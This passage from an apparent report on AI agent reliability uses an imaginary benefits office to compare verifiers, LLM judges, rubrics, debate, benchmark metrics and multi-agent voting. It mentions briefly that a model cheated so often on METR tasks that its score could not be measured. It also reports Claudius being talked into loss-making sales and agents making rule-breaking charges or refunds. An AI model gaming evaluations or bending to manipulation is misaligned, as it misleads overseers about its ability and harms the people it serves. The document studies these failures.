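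The usual protection is a second check that plays no part in producing or selecting the answers. Stroebl and colleagues held a larger set of tests in reserve, which let them count the wrong programs that had passed the first set. Had they used the same tests to select the programs and to score them, every accepted program would have counted as right. The office can do the equivalent by having staff decide a random sample of accepted claims from scratch, without seeing the verdict, and keeping the results out of the model's training. If the verifier accepts 1,910 wrong claims a year, about one in 46 of the sampled claims will contain an error, so a sample of 2,000 should turn up about 43. A sharp rise in that number would show that the verifier had stopped working, even if the share of claims it accepted had improved.

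## What can be checked when a task has no single right answer?

Staff who decide a benefit claim from scratch can compare their result with the model's, because both consist of the same ten decisions. They can't do this with two memos on whether to pay benefits weekly instead of monthly, which may make different recommendations for good reasons, or the same recommendation for different reasons. Writing such memos, recommending hires and planning research are open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable outputs and no exact test of correctness.

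### Why free text defeats a vote

Two memos are almost never identical, so a program has to group them by meaning before it can count votes. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, did this with embeddings, the lists of numbers that the Six Sigma Agent also uses to represent meaning. Their program picks the output nearest the centre of the largest group. This method helped most where a right answer existed. With two small models, it beat a random choice by up to 17 percentage points on competition mathematics and up to 4 on programming, but by only about one point on news summaries, which the researchers scored by how many words each shared with a reference summary. Asking a model to read all the candidates and pick the most consistent one was less dependable, and on the programming test one model's score fell by about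 two points as the number of candidates grew.

Answers with similar embeddings can express different ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared answers from 25 language models to open-ended requests and found an average similarity between models of 71% to 82%. They warned that an ensemble of different models may add little diversity. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. They found that 20% to 32% of these pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers alike. A program that grouped memos at this threshold could put a memo in favour of weekly payment with one against it. Pairs in the original data passed the threshold two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains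 to be explained. But neither team collected answers from people for comparison, so nobody knows whether the models are unusually alike.

Even real agreement may only reflect a convention. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. A vote among these answers would select the river by a margin of hundreds, but that would not make it a better metaphor than the others. Likewise, if most of the memos recommend a pilot scheme, they may do so because policy memos usually do.

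### Why there is nothing to compare with

An office may have no answer to check against for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Reason | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An answer exists but is costly to check | Whether research supports the memo's claim that weekly payment reduces rent arrears | Pay for checks on the claims that matter most |
| The answer will be known only later | Whether a new employee will do the job well | Record the prediction and compare it with the result |
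| People disagree about what counts as good | Whether less hardship is worth higher running costs | Have someone with the authority to do so set the priorities |

Waiting for the result, however long, checks only some of the model's decisions. A year after hiring, the office can see how many of the people the model recommended turned out badly. It learns nothing about the applicants it turned down, so it can't tell how many good ones the model rejected.

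Disagreement about what is good is easy to mistake for error. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge each pair of answers to open-ended requests, and the judges often disagreed. LLM judges matched the human ratings less well on answers that divided people, even when the overall quality was similar. If half the staff prefer a memo that puts hardship first and half prefer one that puts cost first, a model that picks either memo sets a priority for the office, and a score of 7 out of 10 would not show this.

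A single hiring recommendation can involve all three problems. The office can phone a university to confirm a candidate's degree, but it has to wait to see how the candidate performs. Its managers may never agree on whether language skills matter more than experience.

### Splitting a document into claims

Parts of a memo can still be checked sentence by sentence. A program splits the document into claims, looks for evidence on each and marks it as supported or unsupported. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written answers about the news, requires each claim to make sense by itself, be specific enough to verify, contain a single assertion and keep the meaning of the original. Models split text fairly well. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports splitting problems in 11 of 120 passages, most of them minor, such as a slight shift in meaning. Leaving a claim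 with several parts unsplit is riskier, because a verifier may accept the whole claim on evidence for one part. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes this as a recurring error.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested claim checkers on reports by research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. The 15 reports contained 621 test claims, 120 of which had planted errors. Four older checkers, which rely on short extracts from search results, were right on 52.5% to 58.5% of the claims. A new one, which summarises whole documents and then asks follow-up questions about details, was right on 83.4% with the same underlying model. The published results imply that the new checker accepted 88% of the supported claims and about a quarter of the unsupported ones. By the odds rule for verifiers, a claim's odds of being supported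 therefore rise less than fourfold when it passes. Each check cost $1.16, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%.

The meaning of a pass also depends on the marking rules. Raters for *NewsBench* mark a claim true unless clear evidence contradicts it, even if the evidence is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues count inconclusive claims as unsupported. The same memo could therefore do well under one rule and badly under the other.

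A memo can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate category for claims that have support in a source but are defeated by missing conditions or omitted contrary evidence. Suppose the memo correctly reports a trial in which weekly payment reduced rent arrears, but leaves out that the claimants also received budgeting advice. Every claim in the memo would pass a check against its source, but the recommendation may still be wrong.

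### Written rubrics, and who decides what a program can check

A rubric is a written list of criteria that describes what earns each score. The criteria can apply to the document as a whole, such as whether a memo compares at least two alternatives. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prepared 1,099 criteria for 40 research tasks. Language models drafted the criteria, three people reviewed each one, and the researchers finalised the list before scoring any report. Of the 776 criteria for judging a report by itself, 669 concern whether it did what the task required. None of the 776 concern the quality of its reasoning, which the researchers assessed by comparing reports directly.

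Some criteria don't need a judge. A program can check whether a payment notice went out within three days, but it can't check whether the notice explained the decision adequately. An office with thousands of rules might want a language model to sort them into these two kinds. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested four models on this task, using 73 conditions from 20 families of rules that govern one working credit agent. The models classified each condition by whether a fixed procedure could settle it from stated facts, without interpretation. According to labels based on the rule set, 49 conditions could be settled this way and 24 required judgement. Every model wrongly classified some of those 24 as checkable by a program. Claude Opus made this mistake on 29% of them, Llama-3.1-70B on 46%, Claude Sonnet on 62% and GPT-4o on 71%.

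Rhodes suggests that these rules look mechanical because they name data fields. One rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer has explicitly given it. A program could look up the consent field, but the agent fills in that field, so the check would only confirm the agent's own account. Leaving such a rule to a program is a mistake that nobody will probably notice, because a condition that a program has passed never reaches a judge. The opposite mistake, sending a simple date comparison to a language model, wastes money but does less harm.

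Agreement between the models gave little protection against mistakes. All four classified the same 41 conditions as checkable by a program, but seven of those needed judgement. Unanimous answers were right 97% of the time on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance for American brokers, but only because the models were biased in different directions there. Rhodes then tried a test that doesn't depend on the models' answers. Each proposed check had to use data that the agent can't write, respond when that data changed and give the same result when the record was only reworded. The test rejected five of the seven mistakes, but it approved only 20 conditions in all, and three of those still needed judgement.

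The error rates are based on only 24 conditions from one agent, so their 95% confidence intervals are about 35 percentage points wide. Twenty of the 24 come from rules labelled as needing both a mechanical check and judgement. If those count as checkable by a program, only four remain, and GPT-4o got three of them wrong and Opus one. Most of the models are also old, although a small reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, getting 92% of the 24 wrong. Rhodes considers the direction of the errors reliable but not their size. The direction alone is enough reason for an office to have people sort its rules before a model applies them.

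### Judges that score and judges that compare

An LLM judge can apply the criteria that a program can't, either by scoring one output or by comparing two. Wu and colleagues combined the two methods by having GPT-5.5 score each report on the rubric and then compare pairs of reports, using passages on the same points. People who didn't know which system had written which report had also compared 80 of the pairs, and the judge agreed with them on 69 (86%). Agreement was 77.5% with rubric scores alone and 82.5% with comparisons alone. However, giving the model both reports and asking which was better produced 83.75% agreement, and with so few pairs, chance could explain the difference between this and the full method.

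The judge was least reliable on the judgements an office would most want help with. It recognised none of the seven pairs that people called a tie, and it agreed with people about the quality of evidence on only 58.75% of pairs. The researchers also prepared improved and worsened versions of 40 reports. The full method recognised 80% of the improvements but only 47.5% of the deteriorations, and these figures may overstate its accuracy because the researchers tuned the threshold for a tie on the same examples. Scoring each version separately recognised only 15% of the improvements and 35% of the deteriorations. An office that used such a judge to check whether a revision had damaged a memo would often get the wrong answer.

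Judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. When Wu and colleagues swapped the order of two reports, GPT-5.5 changed its choice of winner in 6.5% of comparisons. On a subset of the tasks, a DeepSeek model did so in 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15.3%. Running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results reduces this position bias but doubles the number of comparisons. It does not reduce a judge's preference for longer answers or for answers written by the same model as the judge.

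The choice of judge can affect which system appears best. The DeepSeek judge ranked the research systems exactly as GPT-5.5 did, but the correlation between Gemini's ranking and GPT-5.5's was only 0.4. These comparisons don't show which judge is right. Using all three would help less than it seems, because judges often share errors.

### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two models defend opposing answers before a judge, which can be a person or another model. Each side tries to win by exposing flaws in the other's case. The judge may be able to settle a question it couldn't have answered alone, because it only has to follow the points in dispute. Debate can fail if the judge rewards the more persuasive side, or if neither side mentions the decisive fact.

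Huang and colleagues tested a simple method related to debate, with one challenge and no rebuttals. Specialists with doctoral-level training first judged claims from research reports in their own fields. If a research agent disagreed with a verdict, it submitted its own verdict and evidence, and the specialist decided which case was stronger. The researchers measured accuracy on claims with known answers, which they had hidden among the rest. The specialists were right on 60.8% of these by themselves, about 80% after the first challenge and 90.9% after two more rounds with better agents.

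In the first round, the agent corrected the specialist on 22.4% of the hidden claims and misled the specialist on 2.8%. On another 11.2%, both were wrong, and the specialist never found the right answer. Shared errors limit voting in the same way.

The improvement from 60.8% to 90.9% probably overstates the benefit of the challenges. The specialists looked at the same claims several times, which may have helped regardless of what the agents wrote. About four in five of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so a specialist who rejected everything would have scored about 80%. The initial 60.8% mostly shows how easily experts overlook a plausible error in a long report.

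### Choosing the best-supported answer

A judge that can examine evidence can choose an answer other than the most common one. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each task and gave another model tools to search the records of all eight runs. This aggregator compares the final answers, checks where they differ against what each run found, and writes its own answer. Reading selected parts of the records added only 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs.

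One test used obscure factual questions that require long web searches. GLM-4.7-Flash, the smallest model tested, answered 27% of them correctly in a single run, and at least one of its eight runs was correct on 59%. A majority vote reached only 33%, while the aggregator reached 56%. The right answer was often in the minority, but the aggregator could identify it from the evidence behind it.

The same method works on long answers, where a vote isn't possible. On difficult medical questions, the aggregator raised the same model's score from 8.7 to 28.0, while a version given only the eight final answers reached 15.7. An LLM judge scored the answers against a rubric, so these results are less certain than those on factual questions. For the memo on weekly payment, the method could favour one draft that found a relevant trial over seven that missed it.

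### What expert reviewers found

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who had already spent months on the question. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for experiments. At least one of the original authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

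The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete manuscripts. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful signal existed.

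The agents also had access to AI reviewers. One saw only the finished paper and a review form, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the faults that the authors later named, but it listed them among minor complaints and mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the authors rejected outright. Both agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a different approach. They also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. In the benefits office, a judge could likewise return a memo ten times and get back the same weak argument, worded more cautiously each time.

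Two papers can't establish how well agents do research in general. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who ran the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and their interpretation. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in much the same way, but more capable models have since appeared.

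Expert review is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If an office relied on one manager to approve each memo, some verdicts would probably depend on which manager reviewed it.

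### Is judging easier than producing?

People can often recognise good work that they couldn't have done themselves. A manager who could not design a trial may still notice that it lacks a comparison group. If models can do this too, an office could generate many drafts, discard the bad ones and even train a better model on the verdicts. The aggregator is encouraging evidence that they can, because it used the same model as the runs it judged and did far better than a typical run. Huang and colleagues also replaced the specialists with agents. In every pairing, an agent that judged between its own verdict and another agent's was more accurate than the other agent alone.

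This advantage shrinks when the judge has to find evidence it wasn't given. To discover that a memo omits the most important study, a judge must search the literature, which is much of the work of writing the memo. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy was similar whether the stronger agent judged the weaker one's work or the reverse. They concluded that the available evidence limited accuracy more than skill at judging did.

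A judge may also miss the same problems as the model it judges. Rhodes tried approving mechanical checks when their verdicts matched those of a judge model. Checks that matched the judge on one set of cases usually matched it on new cases too. But closer agreement did not reliably identify which conditions a program can settle, because a check can reproduce the judge's mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. Where people disagree about what is good, there is no correct answer for even a skilled judge to recognise.

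The AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' papers, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, so the rejections don't show that models can tell good research from bad. The office would have the same problem if it tested a judge only on weak memos, so it would also need to include some that its own experts consider good.

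## Why do benchmark scores say so little about reliability in deployment?

An office choosing a model will probably start with benchmark scores. Most of these give the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model completed, often in a single run. The office can work out from a score of 90% how many tasks the model failed, but not whether it would fail the same ones again or whether the claims the office handles resemble the test tasks.

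### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated attempts at a task with two measures. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

Suppose a model gets a certain kind of claim right 90% of the time. Over five attempts, pass@5 is 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%, while pass^5 is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Pass@*k* is the right measure when a dependable check, such as a proof checker, can pick out the successful attempt. The benefits office usually has no such check and decides each claim once. If five families in the same circumstances apply, pass^5 is the chance that all five get the right decision.

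Benchmarks average these figures over many tasks, and an average can hide a failure that keeps recurring. The two imaginary models below have the same score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each task | 90% on every task | 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth |
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| pass@5 | 99.999% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 59% | 90% |

A majority vote over three calls would raise model A's score to 97.2% and leave model B's at 90%. Model B would still be easier to manage if the office knew which claims it gets wrong, because staff could take those over. Otherwise, the same kind of claimant would lose every time.

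Real models fall somewhere between the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average would be 50%, its pass^6 about 34% and its pass@6 about 66%. A model with an even chance on every task would have the same average, but its pass^6 would be 1.6% and its pass@6 98.4%. Retrying therefore helps much less than the average suggests.

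### The price of a higher success rate

METR fits a curve to each model's success rates on tasks of different lengths. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model added to the chart in May 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about three hours, which is less than a fifth as long.

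Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for some slightly older models, taken from the data file in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4 hours) | 49 minutes (21–105 minutes) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6 hours) | 66 minutes (32–132 minutes) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6 hours) | 70 minutes (27–170 minutes) |

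Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 40%. The confidence intervals are too wide to show whether the two grew at different rates. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes METR's David Rein on the Opus 4.6 result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks in its set, and its chart now carries a warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable. A later attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol also failed to produce a robust figure, because the model cheated so often.

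No official figure exists for 99%, the success rate at which the benefits office starts. METR says that measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The fitted curve gives a rough estimate. For Mythos Preview, raising the odds of success from 1 to 1 (50%) to 4 to 1 (80%) shortens the task by a factor of about 5.3. Odds of 99 to 1 are about 4^3.3 to 1, so the task has to be shorter than at 50% by a factor of about 5.3^3.3, or roughly 250, which makes it about four minutes long.

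The four-minute figure could easily be wrong by a large factor. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Because four minutes falls within the two-to-30-minute range, a small change in the required success rate could mean a large change in task length.

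### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures of four properties. Its approach comes from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers have to show that a system fails rarely and predictably.

| Property | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
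| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data formats change and when somebody rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on successes than on failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Each agent did every task five times under normal conditions. It also did the tasks with reworded instructions, with altered data formats and with tools that failed a fifth of the time.

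Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some attempts, even though the researchers had turned off the models' deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. An office that left the randomness on might well see more variation.

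Some properties improved much more than others. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rate better. They handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when someone reworded a request. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

A model that is right on 90% of claims and reports 90% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to decide which claims to check. For that, the model has to report lower confidence on the claims it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that models had generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, the kind of mistake a benefits office would most want to catch.

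Part of the lag behind accuracy may come from how the researchers define consistency. For each task they calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures out of five score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that goes from always failing a hard task to solving it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0 as it improves. This makes sense if consistency is meant to be independent of accuracy, but an office would rather have the improved agent, so it needs to look at both accuracy and consistency.

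Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and that an LLM judge assessed safety. They also used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Leaving out the faulty tasks improved the models' calibration as well as their accuracy, since a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

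### Tasks that arrive ready to solve

Benchmark tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with complete instructions and a result that a program can score. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new employee or freelance contractor with no prior knowledge of the project. An experienced employee might finish the same work much faster. Like a new employee, the agent in the benefits office wouldn't know, for instance, that a local employer's payslips always show holiday pay twice.

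METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when the assessment covered the whole work instead of only what a program could test. Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use, for example because nobody else can understand it.

Some benchmarks try to include more of the complications of real work. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with its own websites, data and coworkers to talk to. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks by itself. It managed many of the simpler ones but could not do the long and difficult ones. Those agents are now long out of date, so the 30% mainly shows how far agents lagged on workplace tasks when models already scored well on short questions.

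METR widened its tests in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on millions of problems whose answers a program can check, which may explain why models improve fastest on those problems. The memo on weekly benefit payments is closer to the tasks on which models lag.

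Records of actual use are another way to measure the gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about agents' work inside those companies. He finds that the agents complete much shorter tasks than forecast. The length of the tasks that agents inside OpenAI complete with 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October than predicted. He attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, and points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to mark them.

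That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect. Employees choose which tasks to give an agent and may give it harder ones as it improves, so the measured success rate could rise slowly even if the agent were improving quickly. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has not released comparably detailed figures.

### Systems that change after the test

A benchmark stays the same between runs, while an office changes its forms, moves its database, and replaces its software and its model. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed teams that build agents and found that a newer model could break a working system. Developers fit their instructions and tests to the way one model behaves, and a replacement with a higher benchmark score may behave differently. Some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside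 the new one. An office would have to remeasure *p* and its verifier's acceptance rates after every upgrade.

People also react to what an agent does, and a fixed set of tasks can't reproduce that. Anthropic let a version of its Claude model, called Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claudius had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money in its first phase, and that employees talked Claudius into selling them products, especially tungsten cubes, at a heavy loss. Claudius did some parts of the job well, such as finding suppliers of unusual goods, but Anthropic concluded that it had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully and that the company would not have hired it.

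The second phase went better. Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gained new tools, including software for tracking customers. The business also expanded to New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. According to the news site The Decoder, Claudius could still be manipulated and still made legal errors, and without strict guidelines it tended to be too friendly to customers.

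The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the better models, because Anthropic kept changing the set-up and credits those changes with stabilising the business. One shop with a friendly clientele is also a small sample. But the trial does show a weakness that an average score would miss, because customers look for requests that work and repeat them. If a benefits model accepted a certain kind of badly forged letter one time in a hundred, applicants could find that out and send more of them, and the error rate measured on last year's claims would no longer apply.

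### Short runs with people close by

Organisations that already use agents seem to deal with unreliability mainly by limiting what the agents do. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. The survey results come from the 86 practitioners whose systems were in use or being piloted. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. 74% relied mainly on people to check quality, and about 93% served human users rather than other software. Reliability was the biggest challenge in development.

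Ten steps is also the length of a claim in the imaginary benefits office. Stopping there gives errors little room to compound, and a person can correct them before they reach another file. The limit therefore partly substitutes for a verifier. With this limit, an organisation can report success with its agents without having shown that they could work unattended.

Three-quarters of the teams used no formal benchmark, often because none existed for their work and creating one was hard. They relied instead on expert feedback or on comparing two versions in use. Two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, so there would often be time for extra votes or checks.

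Many of the survey's respondents came through the researchers' own networks, most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and firms whose agents had failed had less reason to take part. Pan and colleagues ask readers not to treat the percentages as fixed estimates. The models date from 2025, and teams may allow longer runs now. The figures measure how much freedom developers gave their agents, not how often the agents made mistakes.

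How much freedom an agent can safely have depends on what happens to its mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because somebody reads its work before it takes effect. The same agent would be unacceptable if its output were final. Programmers may have adopted AI tools so quickly because they already reviewed each other's code.

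### More work than people can review

That arrangement depends on reviewers keeping up. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year. The measure of productivity was the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before somebody merges it into the shared code.

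The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average monthly pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. After comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, the researchers attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to AI, and they can't rule out that the keenest developers would have sped up anyway. Pull requests didn't get smaller, so developers had not simply split up their work to meet the target.

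Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many to review. The company relied mostly on automated review to handle the extra work.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
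| Given a written comment by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number approved without comment doubled. Reviewers had evidently reached the limit of what they could read closely, and the extra pull requests were approved with just a click or based on a program's review. Changes the company labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author.

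Quality did not visibly collapse. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose by about two-thirds. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These figures can't show whether the code was as good as before, because the merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are as well as on how good the work is. Suppose that 80% of proposed changes are sound, and that reviewers accept 98% of the sound ones and 33% of the faulty ones. They merge 85% of all changes, and about 8% of the merged changes are faulty. If instead 86% are sound, and reviewers accept 98% of those but only 5% of the faulty ones, they still merge 85%, but fewer than 1% of the merged changes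 are faulty.

Reverts have a similar weakness, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change. People who read less code will probably notice fewer faults, at least at first. He and colleagues accept that their measures miss unreported defects, service failures, and code that has become hard to maintain. They conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, since it put no limit on spending on AI tools.

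The benefits office could reach the same position without anyone choosing it. If the model lets the office decide twice as many claims with the same number of staff, each file gets half the attention, and complaints may not rise for months. Managers would learn very little from the share of claims approved on review, which is another reason to protect the staff time set aside for random checks.

### Are better models closing the gap anyway?

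Someone who expects rapid progress could reply that these reliability problems are temporary, and that offices should wait for a better model instead of building elaborate votes. Substantial evidence supports this view. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Newsroom America reports a more recent doubling time of about four months.

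The horizon at 80% success has also grown, from 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to about three hours for Mythos Preview, which joined the chart the following May. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, and expects the same at still higher levels. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a chart of 50% success "does not address reliable performance". He is right that the 50% horizon is a poor guide for an office, but he concedes that the 80% chart has the same general shape.

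Models are also becoming able to handle longer tasks, while the tasks in an existing process stay about the same length. A claim that takes a caseworker half an hour today will take about as long next year. If the 99% horizon were four minutes and doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in seven doublings, or a little over two years. On those assumptions, a single call might soon be reliable enough for tasks that now need a vote.

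A lot depends on those assumptions, because nobody has measured the trend at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency improved little over two years in which accuracy rose sharply, so the properties an office needs may not all improve at the same speed. A growing horizon is also weak evidence of whether different models still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that such shared mistakes are more common among accurate models.

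It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from the models themselves. Marcus thinks much of the recent advance probably comes from the software around them, including tools that run code and verify results. He doesn't measure how much, but the second phase of Project Vend is consistent with this, since Claudius got better tools as well as better models. If he is right, voting may become less necessary and verifiers more necessary, because an agent that tests its own work before handing it in is already using a verifier. This helps programmers, who can test code by running it, but the benefits office would still have to find a comparable test for whether a claimant's partner has moved out.

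## Do groups of agents correct one another's errors or spread them?

The benefits office still needs a way to find out whether a claimant's partner has moved out, and it might hope that several agents could check one another. Developers already build groups of agents, which may read one another's answers, share files, or each do part of a job and pass the result on. In the voting methods described earlier, by contrast, the calls answer the same question separately and a program counts the answers.

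Communication between agents can correct an error that a vote would leave in place. Suppose five agents are deciding who lives at an address, and only one has the letter saying that the partner has left. In a vote without discussion, that agent loses four to one, but if it can first show the others the letter, all five can get the decision right.

Agents that communicate are less independent. If five agents choose between two answers, and each is right 99% of the time independently of the others, their majority is wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. If they instead talk first and all copy one of the five, picked at random, each agent is still right 99% of the time, but the majority is wrong once in 100 decisions and every vote is unanimous. Communication therefore helps only if right answers spread more easily than wrong ones. Agents that never exchange messages can also make the same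 error if they all read the same wrong figure in a shared file.

### Debate compared with a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the effects of voting and debate separately. Five agents answered questions from seven tests, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine. The researchers either took a majority vote at once or let the agents read one another's answers and revise their own for two, three or five rounds before voting. In some versions each agent saw all the other answers, in others it saw only some of them, and in others a central agent combined them. The agents all looked for the right answer together, unlike in a debate where two sides argue before a judge.

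| Model | One agent | Best of nine debate set-ups | Plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

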